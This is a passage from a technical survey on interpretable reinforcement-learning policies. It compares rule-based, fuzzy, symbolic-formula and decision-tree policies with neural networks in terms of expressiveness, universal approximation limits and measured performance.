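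In the last test, NUDGE scored 3.60 in the game GetOut, against −20.88 for a neural network trained on the one-enemy version. Delfosse and colleagues also changed a game in which a fish eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones, so that colour mattered instead of size. They manually replaced the predicate for "is bigger" with one for "same colour", and the edited rules scored 3.26 without retraining. The network, which had no comparable help, scored −0.37. This result is evidence that people can edit the rules, but not that the rules generalise by themselves.

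### From soft weights to crisp rules

The simplest way to extract a crisp rule is to keep the option with the highest weight and drop the others. This changes the policy unless one weight is close to 1. Suppose a condition gives P a weight of 0.55 and Q a weight of 0.45. In a state where only Q is true, the condition has a truth value of 0.45 in the trained policy but is false in the extracted rule.

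Zimmer and colleagues therefore push the weights towards 0 and 1 during training. They add random noise to the choice of predicates, switch off parts of the network at random, and gradually sharpen the softmax so that the largest weight approaches 1. They tested these steps on supervised tasks, such as learning what "grandparent" means from a family tree. With all three steps, 95% of training runs gave crisp rules that were right on every test problem, compared with 58% with an ordinary softmax and no noise.

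The extracted program for ON is short:

Move(a, b) ← (OnGoal(a, b) or IsFloor(b)) and not On(a, b) and Top(a)

Zimmer and colleagues simplified this program by hand because the raw output contained repetitions such as "P and P". The letters a and b in the program are variables.

Extraction was much harder for Path, in which the agent must find the shortest route through a graph. Training starts with small graphs and moves on to larger ones. If the weights become crisp early, the agent gets stuck with a rule that works only on small graphs, because further training hardly changes nearly crisp weights, but if they stay soft until the end, the finished policy is hard to make crisp. The soft version solved every test graph. The best crisp policy, which Zimmer and colleagues built by freezing one set of extracted rules and training another on top, solved 72.8% of graphs with 10 nodes and 24.4%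 of those with 50. For the hardest block-moving task, they obtained a working crisp policy only by imitating a teacher.

Delfosse and colleagues measured what the weights contribute in another way. They kept NUDGE's rules for Loot but set every weight to 1, and the score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, slightly below the 0.57 scored by random play. Conditions such as "close by" remained graded, so the drop came from the rule weights alone. The text of these rules therefore leaves out much of the policy.

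### Hybrids and learned predicates

More recent work combines rules with a neural policy. BlendRL runs a neural policy on pixels alongside rules that use a list of objects, and another module sets how much influence each has at a given moment. The neural policy can supply quick, precise reactions that are hard to write as rules. But the rules then describe only part of the agent's behaviour, and a reader also needs to know when they are in control.

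In both NUDGE and BlendRL, a programmer has to define what each predicate means in each game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is laborious. In the Atari game Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" should hold only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any height. In Skiing, the relation depends on the midpoint between two flags.

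GRAIL extends BlendRL by learning these definitions. A large language model first supplies a generic version of each concept, such as what "left" usually means. The agent then adjusts the definition to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the generic version. The penalty has to be weak enough for the definition to adapt to the game, but if it is too weak, the predicate may come to mean something unrelated to its name. This often happens when training uses reward alone, and readers cannot detect it from the written rule.

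In simplified versions of the three games, GRAIL matched or outperformed agents with handwritten definitions. In the full games, Shindo and colleagues report a trade-off between earning more reward and completing the game's actual goal.

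## What each language can express

The logical rules for stacking four blocks also worked for seven, whereas a formula over a fixed list of features cannot take the extra blocks as inputs. But a formula can add a position to a velocity with one symbol, and none of those logical rules does this. Which language is more expressive therefore depends on the policy one wants to write.

A language may represent a policy exactly, or it may only approximate the policy, though as closely as desired. Either may require a formula or rule set too large for anyone to read. Exactness, approximation and size are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

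### One policy in three languages

In the problem Maes and colleagues studied, the sliding point's position y ranges from −1 to 1 and its velocity v from −2 to 2. Their best policy, −sign(y + v), pushes left above the slanted line v = −y and right below it. A formula can express this policy exactly in six symbols.

Two fuzzy rules can draw the same line:

IF y is around 1 AND v is around 1 THEN push −1
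IF y is around −1 AND v is around −1 THEN push 1

All four conditions are Gaussian with the same width σ. The squared terms in the firing strengths cancel, as they did for the two velocity rules, and the weighted average becomes

action = −tanh((y + v)/σ²)

The average has the right sign everywhere. If the agent can only push fully left or fully right, it can use that sign to choose, and the two rules match the formula exactly. If it can also push with any strength in between, the rules only approximate the formula. At y + v = 0.1, where the formula gives a push of −1, the rules give −0.10 with a width of 1 and −0.99 with a width of 0.2.

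The line is slanted because the rule with the nearer centre fires more strongly, and the points equally far from the two centres lie on v = −y. Kuncheva (2000), in *How Good Are Fuzzy If-Then Classifiers?*, proved more generally that if each rule is centred on a labelled example and the strongest rule decides, then with suitable membership functions the rules are equivalent to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the closest example. She also gives two rules whose boundary is exactly a circle. With two features, the boundary between two Gaussian rules can only be a straight line or a quadratic curve such as an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, because setting their firing strengths equal gives a quadratic equation.

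Crisp rules that compare each feature with a threshold can only build a staircase. Take n rules of the form "IF y > p AND v > q THEN push left", with "push right" as the default. The best arrangement divides the range of y into n equal steps and puts each step's threshold for v where the line crosses the middle of the step. Each step then misjudges two small triangles with a combined area of 1/n². All n steps together misjudge an area of 1/n out of 8, so the share of the domain with the wrong action is

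1/(8n)

One rule gets 12.5% of the domain wrong, and ten rules get 1.25% wrong. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 125 rules, and no finite number of rules removes it completely.

The loss in performance is larger than these shares. The one-step staircase reduces to "push against the velocity", the same policy as |v − a|, which was the best formula of up to five symbols that Maes and colleagues found without lookahead. This policy is wrong on an eighth of the domain, but by their scores its gain over random pushing was 46% smaller than the slanted line's. One likely reason is that pushing against y + v tends to bring the point back towards the line, so the agent spends much of its time where the staircase is wrong.

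Adding a derived feature, z = y + v, removes the difficulty, because the rule "IF z > 0 THEN push left", with the same default, is then exact. But the policy is no simpler, because part of it is now in the definition of z, and someone had to know which sum to supply.

Membership functions can hide part of a policy in the same way. Kuncheva extended a result by Klawonn and Klement to show that two fuzzy rules can match any boundary of the form v = f(y) exactly, if "and" means the smaller of two grades. But the construction puts f into the membership functions, and Kuncheva remarks that anyone who knows f might as well use it directly. The construction fails with more than two features. Klawonn and Klement showed that a finite number of rules with this kind of "and" cannot match even a flat plane. Rules that multiply the grades can match one, which is why two product rules were enough for a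 weighted sum of all four cart-pole features.

The length of the formula also depends on the vocabulary. With y in metres, time in seconds and v in kilometres per hour, the policy would be −sign(y + v/3.6). Since 3.6 is not one of the five constants in the grammar, the formula would need several more symbols. The two Gaussian rules would need only a different width for the velocity.

### Universal approximation

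Wang and Mendel (1992), in *Fuzzy basis functions, universal approximation, and orthogonal least-squares learning*, proved that fuzzy systems can approximate any continuous function on a compact domain, meaning one that is closed and bounded, such as a rectangle with its edges. For any positive error, however small, some fuzzy system stays within that error of the function at every point. This result alone does not show that an engineer who insists on readable rules loses nothing.

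The version Kuncheva sets out is for rules whose conclusions are plain numbers. The conditions are Gaussian with positive widths, "and" is multiplication, the output is the weighted average, and every rule has its own centre and widths. A finite number of rules is enough for any permitted error, but that number has no upper limit.

The proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which applies to a family of continuous functions that meets three requirements. Adding, multiplying or rescaling members must give another member. For any two points, some member must take different values at them. At every point, some member must be nonzero. Fuzzy systems meet the first requirement because the product of two Gaussian curves is another Gaussian curve. But when the proof adds or multiplies two systems with ten rules each, it pairs every rule of one with every rule of the other, which gives 100 rules.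 Combining two of these 100-rule systems in the same way gives 10,000.

The theorem does not cover −sign(y + v), which is not continuous. The policy jumps from 1 to −1 at the line y + v = 0. A continuous function has to pass through the values in between, so it is wrong by at least 1 somewhere close to the line. Fuzzy rules can match the policy only outside a thin strip around the line.

Kuncheva outlines a proof that fuzzy classifiers can approximate any boundary on a compact domain if error is measured by area instead of at every point. The proof treats the classifiers as lookup tables with box-shaped cells, and crisp rules can describe such tables equally well. The staircase is an example, since its error of 1/(8n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Algebraic formulas are also universal approximators in the original sense, because they include the polynomials, to which the Stone–Weierstrass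 theorem applies. Tikk, Kóczy and Gedeon (2003), in *A survey on universal approximation and its limits in soft computing techniques*, describe the same property in neural networks, so universal approximation is not a reason to prefer readable rules to the models they are meant to replace.

The rules in the proofs would also be hard to read. Kuncheva points out that each rule has its own fuzzy set for every feature, so with 100 rules the velocity would have 100 different fuzzy sets. A person can cope with three or five, such as "slow", "medium" and "fast". *Additive Fuzzy Systems* (2018) notes that fuzzy function approximation may ignore words altogether, and that simple additive systems with Gaussian conditions reduce to radial-basis-function networks, a type of neural network. For Gaussian rules, the theorem is therefore largely a result about neural networks.

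### A limit on the number of rules

The argument fails because the theorem does not hold for small rule sets. *Sugeno controllers with a bounded number of rules are nowhere dense* (1999) shows that fuzzy controllers with at most a fixed number of rules are "nowhere dense", meaning that they leave gaps everywhere among the continuous functions. If the limit is ten rules, for example, an arbitrarily small change to any continuous policy can produce one that no ten rules can match beyond a certain accuracy, whatever their centres, widths and outputs. According to the paper, universal approximation comes from the number of rules alone, not from the variety of their parameters.

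*Polytopic and TS models are nowhere dense in the approximation model space* (Tikk, Baranyi and Patton, 2002) reports the same for Takagi–Sugeno models with a limited number of components, provided that the functions to approximate are continuous. The 2003 survey claims only that restricting the number of building blocks destroys universal approximation for *some* fuzzy systems. A size limit restricts formulas even more. With at most six symbols and no lookahead, the sliding point has only 8,419 candidate policies, so most continuous policies are not close to any of them.

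These results refute the argument, but they do not show that readable rules perform worse on any particular task. Polynomials of degree ten or less are also nowhere dense among the continuous functions, yet engineers routinely use them with success. The policy a task needs may be close to one that a small rule set can express, even though most functions are not. A policy can also differ from the best one in many states and still earn nearly the same return.

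Tikk and colleagues recommend working out how accuracy depends on the number of building blocks, such as rules, but add that this is possible only if one knows something about how smooth the target function is. A table with one action per cell is a simple example. If the action changes by no more than a known amount per unit of each feature, halving the width of every cell halves the largest possible error. With D features, this multiplies the number of cells by 2 to the power D, or by 16 for the four features of cart-pole. If the action may jump anywhere, there is no way to calculate how the error depends on the number of cells.

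The usual way to write a fuzzy system by hand has the same problem. An engineer gives each feature k labels and writes one rule for every combination, which makes k to the power D rules:

| Labels per feature | 2 features | 4 features | 6 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| 5 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 |
| 7 | 49 | 2,401 | 117,649 |

For the 180 dimensions of the industrial benchmark, three labels each would give a number of rules with 86 digits.

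A full grid can also lose the advantage of fuzzy rules over crisp ones. Kuncheva proved that if the rule base contains every combination of labels and the strongest rule decides, the result is a lookup table with box-shaped cells, whatever the shape of the membership functions. The usual shapes meet her only other condition, a mild one on where membership functions may coincide. For the sliding point, a grid with five position labels and six velocity labels has 30 rules. At best it forms a staircase with five steps, which misjudges 2.5% of the domain, while two well-placed rules make no mistakes.

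So the growth in the number of rules is a property of grids, and a learner that places its rules freely can do much better. According to Kosko (1998), in *Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems*, the best plan with a limited number of rules is to cover the peaks and troughs of the target function first, then put each new rule where the remaining error is largest. This eases the explosion in the number of rules but does not prevent it. The growth becomes linear only in the rare case where the conditions of the rules reflect the exact form of the target function, and Kosko notes that someone who knew that form would not need to approximate it. The derived feature y + v is one such case. The learned policies fall between a grid and this rare case, since a search can discover useful centres and drop irrelevant features without anyone knowing the target.

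### Any number of objects

A fixed list of features cannot cover extra objects the way first-order rules can, no matter how well the learner places its rules. In research on planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, a "general policy" is one that solves every problem of a certain type, regardless of the number of objects.

*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) gives an example in which a gripper has to clear everything off a block x. The policy uses two features. H is true if the gripper is holding a block, and n is the number of blocks above x.

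IF H is false AND n > 0 THEN pick up a block so that n decreases
IF H is true THEN put the block down without changing n

These two rules clear x in the fewest possible steps, for any arrangement of any number of blocks. If the gripper starts empty and there are n blocks above x, this takes 2n − 1 steps. With three blocks above x, the gripper picks up and puts down two of them, then picks up the third.

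The policy relies heavily on the feature n, the number of blocks above x. A plain first-order formula over the predicate "on" can express that a block stands on x, or that a block stands on a block on x, but each further level needs a longer formula. To define n, Ståhlberg and colleagues write a separate condition for each height up to a limit N, so their logical version of the policy is exact only for towers up to that height.

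Some tasks have no perfect general policy, as far as anyone knows. Rearranging blocks into an arbitrary goal arrangement is easy, but finding the shortest way to do it is NP-hard, which means no known method always does it in time polynomial in the number of blocks. A program can apply a fixed set of first-order rules in polynomial time. With three variables and n blocks, it needs to try at most n³ combinations for each rule. If such a set always gave the shortest solution, it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

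A policy that reaches the goal, but not always by the shortest route, may still exist. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, therefore stopped requiring shortest solutions. They found that reinforcement learning methods that aim for optimal policies do not always produce policies that generalise, because optimality and generalisation conflict in such tasks.

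### The number of variables

How much a first-order rule can express depends on how many objects it can refer to at once. A formula can reuse its variables, so two are enough to say that x has a path of two steps to a target: "x has a neighbour y, and y has a neighbour x that is a target". The second x can replace the first because the formula does not refer to the first object again. Logicians call the language with two variables and phrases such as "at least five objects" C₂, and the version with three variables C₃.

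A task with several rovers shows where two variables stop being enough. Each rover has its own map of the places it can travel between, and the agent has to find the rover closest to a soil sample. While following a path, the formula must remember the rover r, the present location x and the next location y:

path of k steps for r from x ← r can go from x to y, path of k − 1 steps for r from y

If all the rovers shared one map, the formula could forget r while following the path.

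Ståhlberg and colleagues tested this limit with graph neural networks, which give each object a list of numbers and update it in rounds, using messages from related objects. These networks are not readable policies, but a theorem that Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 links a simple type of them to logic. It applies to graphs with coloured nodes and one kind of edge, and to networks that start from the colours alone. If first-order logic can define a property of nodes, such a network can compute it if and only if the property can be expressed by a C₂ formula in which every "some" or "at least" refers to neighbours of a node already under discussion. A second theorem shows that networks in which each node also receives a summary of the whole graph can compute every property of nodes that C₂ can express.

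Planning problems have many kinds of relations, some of which involve three objects, so Ståhlberg and colleagues had to adapt the network. They trained it on small problems from eleven tasks to predict the number of steps to the goal, and used it to choose the move with the lowest prediction. It solved all 306 larger test problems, 300 of them in the fewest possible steps. The six longer solutions were all in the rovers task, the only one they had identified in their analysis as needing three variables.

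They checked the explanation on a simpler task where robot vacuum cleaners must reach a dirty spot. When all the robots shared a map, the network solved all 20 test problems in the fewest steps. When each robot had its own map, it solved only one. With the number of robots limited to five, it still solved only four, so the separate maps caused most of the failures.

The experiment is good evidence about the network, but less so about the logic. *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn $C_2$ Features for Planning* (2025) argues, from theory and experiments, that the adapted network does not correspond to C₂ features. The network also gives each object random numbers at the start, which the theorem does not cover. The 300 successes therefore do not show that two variables were enough for those tasks. For several of the tasks, the formulas that Ståhlberg and colleagues wrote by hand are the evidence that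 two variables were enough.

A network may also fail to learn a policy that it can express. The results above come from a network where each object takes roughly the maximum of its incoming messages. A version that added the messages instead found the shortest solution for only 242 of the 306 problems and solved another 28 with longer solutions. Ståhlberg and colleagues say the theory does not explain the difference.

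Policies can use more variables, but the computation grows quickly. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) notes that graph networks gain expressive power if they work with groups of objects instead of single ones. But 100 objects form 10,000 ordered pairs and a million ordered triples. Rule learners face the same problem, since each extra variable multiplies the candidate rules and the combinations of objects to test. The alternative is again to enrich the vocabulary. In 2022, Ståhlberg and colleagues added derived facts to the description of each state, and the networks then solved tasks that need more than C₂. One kind of derived fact joins two relations, as when "parent" applied twice gives "grandparent". Another follows a relation over any number of steps, as "above" does for "on".

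### Counting, recursion and memory

A first-order formula can count only up to a number fixed in advance. It can express "at least three balls are in this room", either with three variables that must stand for different balls or with a counting quantifier, as in C₂, but it cannot express "this room contains more balls than that one" if a room may contain any number of balls. Planning policies avoid this limit by using numerical features, such as n, whose values a program computes before the rules apply.

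Recursion, in which a predicate appears in its own definition, lets a short rule set deal with chains of any length. Zimmer and colleagues give an example with whole numbers, where Succ2 relates numbers that are two apart:

Even(X) ← Zero(X)
Even(X) ← Succ2(X, Y), Even(Y)

These rules define every even number, but a learner that applies them a fixed number of times will find only some. The first round establishes that 0 is even, the second adds 2, and the fifth adds 8, so deriving 10 takes a sixth round. Zimmer and colleagues avoid recursion by giving their network a fixed number of layers, each of which defines new predicates from those in the layer before. This similarly limits the length of a deduction. In the 2021 experiments of Ståhlberg and colleagues, the network had 30 rounds and could find shortest paths of up to 60 steps. A policy that accepts any number of objects may therefore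 still fail when they form a long enough chain.

None of this helps formulas, fuzzy rules or logical rules when the right action depends on something that happened earlier and left no trace in the present state. The policies of de Vries and colleagues used memory variables to get round this limit. Kimura and colleagues' logical rules needed no memory because the program that prepared the agent's inputs recorded which exits it had already taken and included that record in the inputs.

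### How many tasks have short policies

These limits may rarely matter, because although most functions have no short description, the policies people need are not typical functions. Maes and colleagues found that their formulas beat planners that searched ten steps ahead. They suggested that many complex control problems have simple, interpretable policies that perform well, and that earlier research may have underestimated this.

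One good formula is enough to prove the claim for one task. The experiment was fair in that the researchers chose the six benchmarks before seeing any results and left none out. But the tasks have only one to six state variables and two to nine actions, and some of the tests were narrow. For example, the score for the HIV task comes from a single starting state.

Maes and colleagues tried nearly every distinct policy of up to six symbols, so their search also provides evidence of what small formulas cannot do. An evolutionary search that finds no good formula is weaker evidence, because it may have missed one. On the acrobot, the best formula without lookahead scored less than 1% as much as fitted Q iteration, which strongly suggests that the task has no good policy of that size in that language. It may well have a slightly longer one. De Vries and colleagues controlled a different version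 of the acrobot, with hidden velocities, using three short equations. Their equations contain constants such as 1.87, which take more than a few symbols to write in the grammar of Maes and colleagues.

A small policy can also work in a task with many features. On the industrial benchmark, which has 180 dimensions, six fuzzy rules with five conditions in total did slightly better than larger rule sets. Policies for other tasks became large, including the formula for the hopper's third joint and the 256 rules over 1,600 features in *DOOM*.

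The planning results need similar caution. Ståhlberg and colleagues chose most of their tasks from a list of problems that a program can solve optimally in polynomial time, because this suggested that a compact solution might exist. They also simplified several tasks, for example by asking the agent to deliver one package instead of many. Their success shows that general policies exist for tasks chosen this way. Similarly, many control benchmarks are classic exercises based on a simple physical principle, such as pushing the car in the direction it is already moving. The evidence supports the claim that a fair number of control tasks have short, good policies when someone has already supplied suitable features, but an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a new plant has such a policy.

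## Whether readable policies perform worse

Many researchers assume that a policy people can read must earn a lower return than a neural network. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, cite Gunning and Aha for this assumption and Rudin for the reply that it does not always hold. The argument behind it has three premises:

- A large network can represent nearly every readable policy and many others, so the best readable policy cannot beat the best network.
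- Training finds the best policy of each class.
- The score used in the comparison is the score that matters in practice.

The best neural network should score at least as well as the best readable policy, almost as a matter of logic, but the two may tie. The argument that readable policies perform worse also assumes that training finds the best network and that the score reflects real performance. These two premises are empirical and often fail. A readable policy can score higher if training misses the best network, and the policy that scores higher in a faulty simulator may perform worse in reality.

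The shortfall of a readable policy therefore has two parts:

best possible return − return achieved = (best possible − best readable) + (best readable − return achieved)

The first bracket is the performance lost by restricting policies to the readable language, which no algorithm can reduce. The second is the performance lost when the search fails to find the best policy in that language. Published comparisons usually report only the sum of the two, because nobody knows the best readable policy for the task.

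### Measuring the two costs

Small decision trees are an exception, because for small tasks a solver can find the best tree of a given depth. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slippery maze, where each move has a 10% chance of taking the robot into the wrong neighbouring cell. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps because it handles a staircase of cells in one corner badly. Halving the depth adds half a step, or about 4%, which a better search could not avoid.

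Vos and Verwer did this for 13 tasks with up to 2,424 states. They described the task and the tree together as one set of linear constraints, some with yes-or-no variables. A solver then looks for the tree with the highest return and, given enough time, proves that no better one exists. They limited the trees to depth 3, which means at most seven tests and eight leaves. For comparison they ran VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate an optimal policy. The solver finished its proof within two hours on seven tasks. A score of 0 below is random play and 1 is the best possible policy of any size:

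| Task | Best depth-3 tree | Tree from imitation | Cost of the language | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventory management | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| XOR | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |

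The policy language never reduced performance by more than 0.05, while imitation reduced it by up to 0.66. In the XOR task, the right action depends on two features jointly. Testing either feature alone does not help a learner that adds one test at a time, although a few tests together solve the task.

Imitation failed for a different reason on the frozen lake, where the agent slips on ice with holes in it. On a 12 × 12 lake, the optimal policy often crosses the right-hand side, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the policy's actions there. An agent following this small tree never reached that side, and the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. VIPER's tree scored 0.19, while the solver's tree scored 0.68.

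Imitation has another weakness when a task has several optimal policies, because the one it copies may be much more complex than another. Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal trees of depth 2 for a task where the optimal policy from a standard program did not fit into a tree of depth 5.

On the six tasks without a proof, the losses from search and from the policy language remain mixed. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the solver's tree scored 0.43 after two hours and VIPER's scored 0.80, so most of the solver's shortfall there came from the search. Some of the rest probably comes from the language, since a tree with eight leaves cannot use all nine squares.

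The solver also needs a complete description of the task, including every transition probability, so without one researchers have to rely on better learning algorithms. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a tree directly with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and reports significantly higher returns than earlier ways of learning trees. Since the policy language is the same, the earlier trees did worse partly because of how they were searched for. Even when a search finds good policies, it can be slow. Thoma (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, evolved symbolic policies with a median of nearly 100% correct performance, but evolving them took far more computation than training a neural network that did about as well.

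### Mazes with an optimal shallow tree

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that a readable policy can be optimal for a family of mazes. In these mazes, an agent moves on an unbounded grid towards a goal, around k rectangular obstacles. The proof extends the sides of every obstacle across the maze and draws two more lines through the goal. From any starting point, some shortest path leads to a nearby crossing of these lines and then from crossing to crossing until it reaches the goal. The policy therefore needs to store only each crossing's distance to the goal and the next move from there.

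A decision tree can do this. With ten obstacles there are up to 21 lines in each direction. About ten tests find which lines the agent is between. Up to three more choose among the four surrounding crossings by comparing the length of the route through each one, which is the distance to the crossing plus the crossing's stored distance from the goal. In d dimensions the tree's depth grows at most in proportion to log k + 2ᵈ. The 2ᵈ term is 4 in a two-dimensional maze and 1,024 in ten dimensions.

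Mansour and colleagues prove that a shallow decision tree need not lose any return in mazes, and they conclude that interpretability does not reduce performance there. Their theorem does not show that a person could read the tree. They define an interpretable policy as a decision tree and measure its complexity by depth, which is the most tests needed to choose a move in any one state. The tree for ten obstacles can have well over a thousand leaves, and up to 441 crossings need stored distances that come from a separate shortest-path calculation. A person could find the next move in about thirteen tests and still not know the route.

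The theorem also allows only one kind of randomness, in which the agent sometimes stays where it is. So it doesn't cover the slippery maze, where the robot can land in the wrong cell.

### Eight controllers from the same records

The 2020 cart-pole comparison by Hein and colleagues is the easiest place to examine whether readable policies score worse. They scored every policy both in a world model and in the actual benchmark. Two of their eight methods came from classical control theory, three produced black-box policies and three produced readable ones.

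The classical methods also give controllers that people can read. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) fits a linear model to the data and calculates the best weighted sum of the features:

push = 38.8θ + 10.1θ′ + 2.8ρ + 3.9ρ′

As before, θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position, and primes mark velocities. A PID controller reacts to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Hein and colleagues combined one for the angle with one for the position, at weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and tuned them by hand. These are average penalties, so lower is better. The indented rows are single small policies that they printed as examples:

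| Method | What a reader would have to read | World model | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | Weighted sum of four features | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID | Two control loops | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Planner | A new search at every step | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Neural fitted Q iteration | Network that scores actions | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Neural policy | Network that computes the push | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Fuzzy rules, swarm | Four or six rules | 1.82 | 2.69 |
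| – small example | Two rules | 2.02 | 2.72 |
| Fuzzy rules, evolved | Best rules of any size | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| – small example | Two rules, three features | 2.31 | 3.30 |
| Evolved equation | Best equation of any size | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| – small example | Weighted sum of four features | 2.00 | 2.73 |

In the world model, simpler policies perform worse. The two fuzzy rules have a penalty 0.20 higher than the larger rule sets, and the short equation is 0.12 worse than the best equations. In the benchmark these differences shrink to 0.03 and 0.02, no more than the standard errors of the averages. An engineer who had only the model would therefore have chosen a more complicated policy for almost no gain. However, the evolved rules that drop a feature and use only three do clearly worse in both settings.

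The neural policy scored slightly worse than the swarm's fuzzy rules even in the model, where both were optimized for the lowest penalty. Either the swarm did not find the best weights for the network, or the network's fixed layout could not reproduce the rules. In both cases, the network's score understates what neural networks can do.

The comparison has other limits. It includes no policy-gradient or actor-critic methods, the families that dominate deep reinforcement learning, and Hein had helped to develop all three readable methods. The classical controllers were also at a disadvantage, because LQR is designed for a different objective and assumes unlimited force, while the cart's force is limited to 10 newtons. Still, LQR and the evolved equation are much the same policy despite coming from quite different methods, since they give the angle and its velocity similar relative weights,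 with ratios of 3.8 and 3.5.

In industry, the relevant comparison for a readable policy is often the existing controller rather than a neural network. Hein and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers had a PID structure. In such plants, a learned formula would usually replace a controller that engineers can already read.

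### Balancing a physical pole

Hein and colleagues also tried the equation method on a real cart-pole made from cheap parts. Its ultrasonic position sensor and low-cost angle sensor gave noisy readings, and the velocities had to come from differences between successive positions. The policy could therefore use the last ten values of the angle, the position, both velocities and the push, 50 features in all. A person drove the cart with a game pad for about 17,000 steps. Two neural networks learned from this record how the velocities change, and the evolutionary search then produced

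push = 25θ − θ₉ / (0.65 + θ′₈) + ρ₇ + ρ′₁

where a small number means "that many steps ago". The first equation they tried on the hardware balanced the pole.

While the pole moves slowly, the fraction in the equation is about 1.5θ₉, so the policy mostly pushes in proportion to the present angle. Reading the equation also reveals a hazard, because the fraction is undefined when θ′₈ equals −0.65. The velocity θ′₈ is the change in angle per step, so if the angle is in radians, the pole would have to turn 37 degrees between two readings to reach that value. A balanced pole never does that, but a faulty sensor might report it.

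The test shows that the method can work despite noisy sensors and an imperfect world model. It provides little evidence about a trade-off between readability and performance, because Hein and colleagues report no score for the hardware and did not run a neural policy on it for comparison.

### Evolved rule lists

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, evolved decision lists of crisp rules, with a penalty for every test a list contains. To keep the search varied, their program stores the best list found for each combination of length and average threshold. They compared the results with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural method:

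| Task | Rules | Tests | Score of the rules | Score of the DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain car | 5 | 7 | −88.7 | −108.2 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 7 | −75.1 | −94.2 |

The cart-pole policy pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. The search found it in under four seconds, while the DQN took 63 seconds. However, 500 is the highest possible score, so a policy that barely keeps the pole up gets the same score as an excellent one.

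The leads in the other two tasks are less certain than they look, because Shahnazari and colleagues report typical runs, score each policy over only five episodes and give no error bars. The DQN's mountain-car score is from when it passed the success threshold of −110, and further training might have raised the score.

The mountain-car list also has five rules that in practice reduce to "push right if the car is moving right, otherwise push left". The fourth rule applies whenever the position is below 0.60, which is true of every state not covered by the first three, so the fifth rule and the default action can never take effect. The second and third rules depend on whether the velocity is above −0.07, which is the car's speed limit.

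### Trees copied from networks

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, included harder tasks. They trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves to imitate ready-made networks, with these average returns:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 94 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
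| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did about as well on most tasks but lost roughly half the return on the two running robots, half-cheetah and walker. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. Since the trees are imitations, some of the loss may instead come from the search. Guo and colleagues' formulas for the hopper and the bipedal walker show that symbolic policies can handle walking in principle, although the hopper formula was long.

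On the lunar lander task, the tree scored higher than the network it copied, which scored 149. Ringer and Tokic think that network was overfitted, so a network can probably score well above 149.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones and runs the policy again. It keeps a cut only if the return stays above a limit. The cart-pole tree shrank to six leaves without losing performance. In most tasks, the return fell sharply once a tree became smaller than a certain size. Results for the continuous lunar lander were erratic. The tree reached 90% of the network's return with 1,024 leaves, 62% with 126 and 78% with 32. Returns varied so much between episodes that a smaller tree could look better by luck. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a stand-in for readability,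 which they did not test on people.

### Tasks without a comparable rule policy

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, argue that rules become too complex to read when they have to choose every move in a video game. In their system, NEXUS, each neural network learns one skill, such as surfacing for air in the submarine game Seaquest, and chooses the moves for that skill. In the readable versions, rules determine which skills the agent may use. The rules depend on a list of objects supplied by the game software, so the agent does not have to recognise anything in an image.

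Their results also show that a game score can be a misleading measure of how well a policy plays. In Kangaroo, ordinary networks trained on the score mostly fought off threats, while the NEXUS agents also learned to climb and collect fruit. A readable policy with a lower score might still be better at the game as the manual describes it.

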